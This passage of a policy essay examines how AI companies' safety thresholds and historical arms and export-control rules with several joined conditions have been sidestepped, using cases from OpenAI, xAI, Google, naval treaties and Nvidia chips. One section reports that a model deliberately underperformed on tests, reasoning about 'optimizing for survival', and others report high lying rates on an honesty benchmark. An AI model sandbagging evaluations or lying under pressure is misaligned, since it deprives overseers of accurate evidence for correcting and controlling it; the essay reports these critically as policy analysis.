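OpenAI said it had kept the older model below High because the model lacked consistency, the skill that CVE-Bench is meant to measure. In OpenAI's view, even occasional mistakes were incompatible with High if they formed a pattern. The newer model scored only three percentage points higher on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, or 102 attempts, so the newer model succeeded about three more times than the older one. If the attempts were independent, two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

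The improvement on the simulated networks was much larger, from 8 scenarios to 12. But this test is a poor measure of consistency, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time.

OpenAI had also changed the scenarios, and a percentage pass mark means little if the company can do that. In December there were 11, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8 of them, or 73%. By February OpenAI had added four more, none of which GPT-5.2-Codex could solve, so its score fell to 53%. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 of the original 11 and two of the new ones, and passed with 80%. An even older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had scored 82% on the December set, but OpenAI never rated it High.

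OpenAI wrote of "thresholds" on these tests, but its discussion of the results gives no numerical pass mark for any of them. If CVE-Bench had a fixed mark, it was presumably above 87% and no higher than 90%. Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold for that test was a number at all, or whether OpenAI chose it before or after seeing the results. For a biology troubleshooting test, OpenAI does give an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

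The scores support OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex was more capable at hacking overall. They can't show that GPT-5.2-Codex was below High, because that depends on whether a model really has to pass all three tests to be High and where the pass marks were set. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership also reviewed evidence other than the scores.

Tests by the security firm Irregular were less clear-cut. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for the older model. It did slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, at 72% compared with 75%. Neither model solved any of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. If OpenAI had made those scenarios a fourth required test, GPT-5.3-Codex would also have stayed below High.

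### xAI's limit on lying

Publishing a pass mark makes a company's promise much easier to check. xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, issued a framework on 20 August 2025 that made a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on the MASK benchmark a condition for deploying a model.

Such precision is rare. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them.

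MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie, then separately asks what it believes and compares the answers. A response counts as a lie only if the model's beliefs are consistent *and* the response explicitly contradicts them. This measure is also conjunctive, so a model that is evasive or has no settled belief is not recorded as lying.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the company's new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, saying the result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was intended for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

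The framework has no exception for coding models, so xAI broke it, though its defence might have justified a different rule. xAI also wrote in the model card that people could use this model for general chat. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on a user's behalf. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI never directly acknowledged the breach.

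| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | MASK | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | MASK | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | MASK | 63% |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | MASK | 49% |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | MASK | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | Modified MASK | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

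Users could run Grok 4 Fast with or without step-by-step reasoning, and without reasoning it was above the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported that adding an instruction to be truthful would cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without, but xAI did not include one in the instructions it deployed. The model's score therefore ranged from 21% to 63% depending on the set-up, and the framework did not specify which set-up counted.

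xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports the rates of 49% and 46%. Both met the limit but were worse than Grok 4's. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on 49% is about three points, so the true rate could easily have been above half. A score just under a limit doesn't show that anyone manipulated the score. Still, this limit was so lenient that a model could meet it while lying under pressure almost half the time.

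The later scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The 27% score in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes from a "modified version" of MASK. xAI also released a multi-agent mode of Grok 4.20, but gave no honesty score for it because the test interferes with the agents' instructions. The limit still applied at the time, since xAI (2025) had kept it in the December framework it wrote to comply with California's law.

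xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* introduced the "rectified" grading, which doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction, since an actor is not a liar. But nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall from 27% to under 1% was due to the model and how much to the grading.

By then no decision depended on the score. xAI (2026) issued a new framework on 30 June with no mention of MASK and no numerical limit, and described Grok 4.5's result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". There was a good case for dropping MASK. A version of the critical blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* had argued that it "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". But xAI had twice said it planned to add limits tied to other benchmarks, and instead it removed the one it had. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model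 Card* reported that the model was below the framework's safety thresholds for knowledge useful in weapons work, but the framework gives no figures for those thresholds, so outsiders can't check this.

### Google's updated Deep Think

An old result can also keep a new model below a threshold. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode that reasons for longer. Gallagher reports that it scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

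The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that the results supported releasing the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later, accompanied by a separate safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

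That inference is plausible but unproven. The scores are also for a mode that reasons at length and a standard model, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. A model can improve greatly at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to a terrorist, though a company would normally have to test it to find out. If Google did run additional evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. But by the reasoning in its first answer, a company could apply old results to any upgrade that kept the old model's name.

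### How tests can miss a danger

Testing abilities separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. OpenAI's hacking puzzles test isolated skills, not the ability to run a hacking campaign. xAI measured Grok 4.20's dangerous capabilities only in its single-agent mode, although it also released a mode in which several agents cooperate. By dividing up the work, a team of agents may be able to complete an attack that one agent can't. Testing a model without its tools can also miss what it can do with them. xAI expected its coding model to be more capable with tools such as search, and provided them when testing for dangerous capabilities. But it ran the honesty test without tools, even though it had built the model to work with them.

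Testers can miss a danger if they use a weak proxy, even if they do everything else right. A low score on MASK shows that a model seldom contradicts itself under a certain kind of pressure, but falls far short of showing that people can control it. Developers can also draw weak conclusions from a score. Grok 4.20 solved 53% of the challenges on a hacking benchmark, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cyber risk because it did not exceed "the current frontier of capabilities". This reasoning compares the result, after the test, with a baseline that moves as the frontier advances.

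Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to draw out its abilities. Irregular gave OpenAI's models up to 1,000 turns on each challenge and restarted GPT-5.3-Codex when it gave up. A tester who stopped at the first failure would have recorded a lower score. Refusals also lower scores. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer fully about 30% of the time, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which keeps safety training from hiding a capability.

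A test can also understate a model's abilities by withholding tools. OpenAI designed one of its simulated attacks for a model that could browse the web, then ran it without browsing. GPT-5.3-Codex still found the flaw by probing the system, but a slightly weaker model might have failed because it lacked a tool that any real attacker has.

Finally, models may deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did so on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. In about 9% of xAI's audits, Grok 4.20 said that it was being tested, and xAI noted that it might also have recognised other tests without saying so.

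### Pressure to find nothing

A company has a reason to prefer low scores if a high score would force it to slow down. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing certain thresholds would have required a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. GovAI lists this incentive among the justifications for version 3.0 of the policy, and adds that the incentive could have given a misleading picture of the risk.

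Karnofsky also said he did not believe Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. His account of the pressure is credible because it doesn't flatter his employer, although it also helps justify a change he led. His view that the calls were reasonable is harder to assess because he was judging his own company.

Small, defensible testing choices can add up to keep a model below a threshold. Suppose a model would score 55% if the testers did everything possible to draw out its abilities, and the threshold is 50%. The testers don't spend another week improving their instructions to the model, leave out a tool that is awkward to install, exclude some questions with disputed answers, and limit the number of attempts. If each choice lowers the score by a twentieth, the final score is about 45%. Nobody has lied or broken a rule, and a reviewer who examined each choice separately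 might approve them all.

### When a company cannot rule the danger out

A company can resist this pressure by adopting a cannot-rule-out rule, under which it treats a threshold as reached unless the evidence shows otherwise. Weak or ambiguous test results then lead to more protection instead of less.

Anthropic applied this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards against model theft and misuse, called the ASL-3 standards, once a model reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models, so it activated both the security and the misuse standards. The decision shows that a company under commercial pressure can choose stronger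 safeguards when it is unsure whether they are required. OpenAI did the same when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability.

The rule matters a lot for conjunctive triggers. Suppose a company thinks each of three independent conditions is 70% likely to hold. The chance that all three hold is about 34%. A company that acts only when a danger is more likely than not would therefore do nothing, while one that acts unless the chance is below 5% would apply the safeguards.

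Even under a cannot-rule-out rule, a company can avoid the duty by ruling out a single condition. The rule therefore offers little protection if the company accepts a narrow failure on a doubtful test as enough to rule one out. In December, OpenAI in effect treated GPT-5.2-Codex's lack of consistency as enough to rule out High. Two months later, it took a precautionary approach to a model with a very similar score on the consistency test.

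The rule causes more false alarms. If a company protects every model with at least a 5% chance of being dangerous, 19 out of 20 models right at that cut-off will get safeguards they don't need. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model and required people who often used its riskier cyber functions to verify their identity. If the model was not really High, these measures inconvenienced legitimate security researchers, the people OpenAI most wants to help, for little benefit. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 targeted a narrow range of weapons-related requests, so most users would hardly have noticed them.

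The same rule would be much harder to keep if it required a pause. A company would then have to stop work over a 5% chance that a model was dangerous, and it would probably do so several times for every model that actually was. It would have a strong reason to lower its standard for ruling out danger, and the pressure that Karnofsky described would return. The rule is therefore most likely to last where applying safeguards to a model that doesn't need them is only a small burden.

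## How have states and firms avoided rules with several conditions?

Company thresholds for AI are only a few years old, and most of the disputes about them are unresolved. Arms control and export control have a much longer record. In each of the five cases below, a rule applied only if several conditions were all met. A state or firm kept, or was accused of keeping, most of what the rule was meant to restrain while one condition was unmet. The evidence of intent is much stronger in some cases than in others.

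### Gas shells, 1914 and 1915

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague on 29 July 1899, banned the use of projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". A weapon was therefore covered only if it was a projectile, spread such gases, and had no other purpose. The ban also applied only in wars between states that had joined the declaration, and it lapsed if any other state entered the war. The United States never joined, so the ban arguably lapsed when it entered the First World War in 1917.

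By then Germany had already used two weapons that each failed a different condition. In October 1914, near Neuve-Chapelle, its artillery fired about 3,000 shells that held shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. The shrapnel was meant to wound, so spreading the irritant was not the shells' sole object. The powder was so weak that the troops under fire apparently did not notice it. In April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers released chlorine from more than 5,000 cylinders, which were not projectiles, and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches.

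German defenders of these attacks relied on the declaration's wording, but the designs might have been the same without it. Shrapnel made the shell useful even if the irritant failed. Cylinders could release far more gas at once than the available guns could deliver, and Germany was short of shells. The Hague rules on land warfare separately banned poison, so staying outside the declaration did not make the attacks lawful.

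The word "sole" was easy to overlook. When Britain joined in August 1907, its minister at The Hague left it out of a letter published by the UK Foreign Office (1907), describing the promise as covering projectiles "the object of which" was to spread gas. This may have been a slip, but it suggests that he thought of the declaration as a ban on gas shells in general. His wording would have weakened the argument from shrapnel.

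The 1925 Geneva Protocol closed this loophole by prohibiting the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", regardless of how they were delivered or what else the weapon did. Italy had ratified the Protocol but still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, even though the improved wording left it no technical excuse. The 1993 chemical weapons treaty extended the ban to possession.

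### Japan's small aircraft carrier

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 defined an aircraft carrier as a warship that displaced more than 10,000 tons, was designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft, and was built so that aircraft could take off from and land on it. The treaty (UK Foreign Office, 1924) limited Japan's carriers to 81,000 tons in total, compared with 135,000 each for the United States and the British Empire. Japan declared its two large carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, at 26,900 tons each, which left it 27,200. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less would not count toward the limit.

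Japan designed the *Ryujo* at about 8,000 tons and began building it in November 1929. Naval historians generally attribute its size to the treaty. This is a good inference, because a ship that small could carry few aircraft and Japan had little tonnage to spare. Size alone would not prove it, since Japan had designed an even smaller carrier, the *Hosho*, before the treaty existed. A ship of 8,000 tons was lawful, so the navy did not have to hide its purpose.

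Five months later the London naval treaty removed the displacement condition. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* covered any surface warship designed exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Japan now had little to gain from keeping the *Ryujo* small, so it added a second hangar. The finished carrier was well over its declared 8,000 tons and so top-heavy that the navy had to rebuild it.

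The London drafters kept the word "exclusive", so a landing deck on a cruiser did not make it a carrier unless the ship was designed exclusively as one. This left room for hybrid ships, but another part of the treaty allowed landing decks on no more than a quarter of each navy's cruiser tonnage. When drafters can't close a gap, limiting its use is a sensible second choice.

The Washington treaty also contained a disjunctive definition. It classed any new warship other than a carrier as a "capital ship", the class that included battleships, if it displaced more than 10,000 tons *or* carried a gun larger than 8 inches. Navies responded by building cruisers of almost exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. These cruisers were much weaker than battleships because staying outside the definition meant limiting both size and firepower, whereas staying outside the definition of a carrier meant limiting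 only size.

### Missiles just below 300 km and 500 kg

The Missile Technology Control Regime, begun in 1987, is an informal arrangement among states that export missile technology. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all such exports. The 500 kg threshold was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead.

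Russia offers an export version of its Iskander missile, the Iskander-E, with an advertised range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. The Russian army's own version flies considerably farther. The designers probably chose the export figures to stay below the Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds of 300 km and 500 kg, and sellers advertise them because they make the missile easier to export. Members of the regime could reply that this is compliance, since they set the thresholds and meant to leave smaller missiles on the market.

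The Iskander-E falls short on both figures, although falling short on either should be enough to escape the category. One reason is that, under the regime's rules, governments are to take account of the ability to trade range for payload. A rocket with a lighter warhead flies further, so a missile advertised at 280 km with an 800 kg warhead might reach 300 km with 500 kg, which would put it in the strictest category. Lightening the warhead can't move a missile limited to 280 km with 480 kg into that category, because its payload is already below 500 kg. The range limit also matters because a less strict category covers rockets with a range of 300 km whatever their payload.

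The trade-off was central to a dispute over China's M-11 missile, whose usual published figures are close to those in the example. The United States imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993 over transfers of M-11 technology to Pakistan, while China denied breaking its commitments. In a joint statement in October 1994, China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. Under this wording, the ban covered a missile that could do so in any configuration, even if the seller advertised a different one.

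In 1993 the members added a rule based on the buyer's purpose. By default, they refuse to export any missile, whatever its range or payload, if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction. A seller can't avoid this rule by making a warhead 20 kg lighter, but a government that doesn't want to lose a sale can decide that it has seen no evidence of such an intention.

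Applying the trade-off rule to AI would mean judging a model by the most dangerous combination of tools, instructions and attempts available to a user. The same model can score on either side of a limit, as the results of xAI's Grok 4 Fast on a test of honesty showed.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with a range between 500 and 5,500 km. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* quotes the American finding that Russia had broken its obligation "not to possess, produce, or flight-test" a ground-launched cruise missile in that range.

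Under the treaty, a cruise missile test-launched from land did not count as ground-launched if it met all of these conditions: it was not meant for use from the ground, and it was tested at a test site from a fixed launcher that was used only for testing and was distinguishable from operational ones. This exemption let both sides develop missiles for ships and aircraft. Inspectors or satellites could check the launcher, but the missile's intended use depended on the state's plans.

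The American account, given in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* in November 2018, is that Russia first tested the 9M729 missile at well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile below 500 km from a mobile launcher. The long-range tests could pass as development of a naval missile, and the short-range tests could pass as development of a permitted ground missile. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile that could fly the prohibited distance.

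If this account is right, Russia violated the treaty. The limit applied to what a missile could do, not to how far it had flown from a particular launcher. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) explains that, because of the earlier long-range tests, the 9M729 became illegal as soon as Russia put it on a mobile ground launcher. The exemption would have helped Russia hide the violation, and it worked fairly well. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* dates the first flight tests to 2008, but the United States did not formally accuse Russia until 2014.

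The evidence of intent comes mainly from the United States. Coats said that the tests appeared "purposefully designed to disguise" the missile's capability, but he did not publish the underlying intelligence, and his government was preparing to leave the treaty. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding that December. The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018) reports that Russia acknowledged testing the missile, called it fully compliant, and accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed journalists and foreign military attachés what they said was the missile's launch container and said the missile had a range of 480 km. A comment under the blog post *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) points out that the briefing did not address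 the fixed-launcher tests. Coats had also complained that Russia would not answer questions about them. Russia's silence about the tests makes the American account more believable, although a state may have other reasons for not discussing its missile tests.

Nobody repaired the wording. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and the treaty ended.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2022) told exporters that the limits applied only to chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision and could "also" exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. The data transfer speed counted traffic in both directions over all of a chip's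 connections, according to the wording quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*.

The condition about connections had a technical rationale. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training. The condition also kept the rule narrow. Kendler said that the bureau had focused on the items of greatest concern so that the controls would have "the least possible impact on commercial activity".

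Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. It introduced the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, which kept the processing performance that the rule measured but had slower connections. In the table, performance is Nvidia's published 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by 16, so the 2022 limit of 300 becomes 4,800.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
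|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Not restricted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not restricted | Not restricted |

Nvidia did this openly. It said in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test and that nobody could program the chip to exceed it. Export Compliance Daily says Nvidia developed both chips to comply with the controls. The company had a fair defence, because the government had published two figures, said it wanted to restrict as little trade as possible, and allowed sales of chips that fell below at least one of the figures.

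But slower connections turned out to be only a small disadvantage, as the model of avoidance costs would predict. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, with software designed to make good use of the slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) likewise explains that some of the chips the bureau's rule had missed offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

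Other parts of the 2022 package also combined conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. On a literal reading, the same machine spread over a larger space was not a supercomputer. Kendler advised exporters who knew a customer's computing capacity but not its floor space to ask the bureau. For chip factories, by contrast, the licence requirement applied if the exporter knew that the factory made advanced chips *or* did not know what it made, so a seller could not avoid the requirement by remaining ignorant.

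### How the chip rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security fixed the rule a year later. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that the rule would no longer consider "interconnect bandwidth" and would restrict chips that exceeded either of two limits. A chip now met the strictest definition if its performance was at least 4,800, or if its performance was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

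According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density limit would capture the A800 and H800. Deleting the condition about connections would have been enough to capture both, since their performance exceeds 4,800. The density limit dealt with a different workaround, buying a larger number of smaller chips. For example, two chips that each have a performance of 2,400 and an area of 300 square millimetres together match one chip at the 4,800 limit, though neither reaches it alone. Each has a density of 8 (2,400 divided by 300), so the new rule covers them. A chip with a performance of 1,500 would still fall outside the rule, but a customer would need more than three to match one chip at the limit.

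The bureau also created a lower tier for chips just below these limits, which sellers could export to China only after notifying the bureau and giving it 25 days to object. Consumer chips got a conjunctive exemption, which applied if a chip's performance was below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. Without the performance limit, a company could have sold a very powerful chip for data centres by calling it a gaming chip.

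Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was just below the lower tier. One route into that tier required performance of at least 2,400, and the H20 had 2,368. The other required a density of at least 3.2, and the H20 had about 2.9. Nvidia could still avoid the new rule, but only by giving up much more performance. The H800 had kept all of the H100's 16-bit performance, while the H20 had only 15% of it. However, Nvidia restored the fast connections, which no longer counted, and gave the chip fast memory, which had never counted and matters a lot for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, but the government changed its position that summer.

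The government had not restored the condition about connection speed by early December 2026, but it had made some powerful chips easier to export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, officials judge applications for certain chips bound for China or Macau case by case instead of presuming refusal. The chip's performance must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delays, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to American customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips. If any certification is missing, officials presume refusal.

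An exemption can be hard to misuse and still allow most of what an earlier rule was written to stop. This conjunctive exemption has many conditions, but its limit of 21,000 is more than four times the 2022 limit, and the bureau says that Nvidia's H200, a more capable chip than the H800, qualifies.

None of these limits on chips prevented a Chinese company from renting chips in a third country. The bureau had noted reports of this in October 2023 but restricted it only in November 2026. It wanted to stop companies from circumventing its existing controls "through remote computing arrangements", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The department issued an "interim final" rule, which let it bypass much of the usual process, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions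 on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

The new trigger also has several conditions. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence if an exporter knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to a company that is based, or has its ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

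"Significant" means a combined performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals 2,500 chips with a performance of 4,800 each, or about 760 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two connected buildings. On a plain reading, though, a customer could rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked centres. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips need to communicate, but reasonably well for running many copies of a finished one. The law firm already advises operators to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves affected customers from the rest. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

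### Two better drafts

The drafters of the 1997 landmine treaty removed a weak condition before anyone could exploit it. A 1996 protocol had defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. A manufacturer could have argued that a mine able to kill both pedestrians and vehicle crews was primarily for vehicles. The 1997 treaty left out "primarily", so it covers any mine designed to be set off by a person, even one with another purpose. Under similar wording, the shrapnel in Germany's 1914 shells would not have exempted them.

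The word had a legitimate purpose. Some anti-vehicle mines have a device that sets them off if someone tampers with them, and several states wanted to ensure that these mines would not count as anti-personnel mines because of it. The drafters of the 1997 treaty addressed this in a separate sentence, under which such a device alone does not make an anti-vehicle mine an anti-personnel mine. A narrow exception is less open to abuse than an adverb that qualifies the whole definition. States still disagree, however, about anti-vehicle mines with fuses so sensitive that a person can set them off by accident.

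The 2008 cluster munitions treaty used "and" to make an exemption strict. It bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each, because these hit a wide area and leave unexploded pieces behind. Some states wanted to keep modern weapons that cause less of this harm. The treaty exempts a weapon on these grounds only if it has all five of the following features:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
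- Each weighs more than 4 kg.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, which carries two guided submunitions, qualifies. The American CBU-105 bomb also uses sensors to find its targets and has safety features, but it carries ten canisters that release forty warheads, so it does not qualify. The conditions also support one another, because a limit of nine submunitions reduces the number left behind when a self-destruction mechanism fails.

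The landmine and cluster munitions treaties have not been tested on most of the states with the strongest reasons to look for gaps, because the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, and in the same year Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. When a rule has no weak condition to exploit, a state that badly wants the weapon may have to withdraw openly. Withdrawal is more honest than avoidance and gives other states some warning, but it does not protect anyone from the weapon. An AI company can similarly withdraw from a commitment by rewriting its framework.

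### Famous failures and quiet successes

These cases do not show how often conjunctive rules fail. People remember them because somebody got around the rule, or because one government accused another of doing so, and fixing the rule usually left documents explaining what had gone wrong. When a rule works, a company may quietly drop a product or a navy may never order a ship, leaving little for a historian to find.

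If failures are better known than successes, researchers could greatly overestimate how often conjunctive rules fail. Suppose states or firms avoided 10 of 200 such rules. If all 10 failures became well known but only 5 of the 190 successes did, a researcher would find 15 cases and conclude that two-thirds of the rules fail, when the true figure is 5%. Hidden avoidance has the opposite effect, because it makes the rules appear to fail less often than they do. On the American account, Russia tested the 9M729 missile for years before Washington accused it publicly, and other cases may never have come to light.

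Disjunctive rules can be avoided too, as the H20 showed, so a list of conjunctive rules that failed can't establish that joining conditions with "and" caused the failures. A better study would start from a complete set of rules, such as every entry on an export-control list in a given year, and record how each rule combined its conditions before checking whether anyone avoided it.

Until somebody does that, comparisons within a single case are more informative than the number of cases. The Washington treaty defined two kinds of ship for the same navies at the same time, and the definition that used "or" forced them to give up more. Nvidia faced an "and" rule and then an "or" rule, with the same customers and much the same technology, and gave up far more processing performance under the "or" rule. The Nvidia comparison is imperfect because the 2023 rule also set a lower performance limit,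 which explains some of the difference between the H800 and the H20.

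## How does the chemical weapons ban combine purpose and lists?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, defines illegal chemical weapons by purpose. It uses lists to determine which chemicals members must report and which factories they must open to inspectors. A state that works only with unlisted chemicals therefore avoids much of the scrutiny, but it is still bound by the ban.

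### Together or separately

Article II contains the treaty's definitions. In the text published by the OPCW (the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which the treaty created to oversee it), "chemical weapons" means any of the following, "together or separately":

- toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, known as precursors, unless an exemption applies;
- munitions and devices specifically designed to cause harm by releasing those chemicals;
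- equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions.

This is a disjunctive trigger. If the treaty had required all three, a state could have kept nerve agent in one depot and empty shells in another, and truthfully said it had no chemical weapons. The OPCW fact sheet *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* gives the separation of components as the reason for counting each one as a weapon. This was a practical problem with binary weapons, in which two chemicals mix to form the poison on the way to the target. Soldiers may add the second chemical only shortly before firing, and until then the shell may contain nothing lethal.

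The words "specifically designed" make the second and third items narrower than the first. An ordinary artillery shell that an army could adapt to carry gas is not a chemical weapon, because the drafters did not want to restrict conventional arms. Such wording can be a loophole, but it matters less here because the chemical counts as a weapon whatever its container. Germany's chlorine at Ypres fell outside the 1899 declaration on gas projectiles because it was released from cylinders, but under Article II the chlorine itself would be a chemical weapon.

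The definition of a chemical weapons production facility also uses "or". It covers equipment for the final stage of making a chemical if the chemical is on Schedule 1, the strictest list, or if it could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above one tonne a year. The second condition covers a plant making a new, unlisted agent. The definition also includes plants that fill weapons, which matters for chemicals such as phosgene, a First World War gas that industry now uses in large amounts. A factory that sold some of its phosgene to an army would not count as a production facility, but the plant that put the phosgene into shells would.

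The drafters chose these conjunctions deliberately. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), the chairman of the negotiations told delegates that wherever the draft listed elements with "or", each was sufficient by itself, and gave the definition of production facilities as the best illustration. The chairman also tried to keep "and/or" out of the text, arguing that it did not belong in a legally binding document.

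### Three conditions for an exemption

The first item in the definition would outlaw bleach if it stood alone. Article II therefore exempts toxic chemicals "intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", provided that their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The exemption is conjunctive, so a toxic chemical that fails the condition on purpose, type or quantity is a weapon.

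There are four kinds of permitted purpose:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare, such as fuelling a rocket with something that happens to be poisonous;
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

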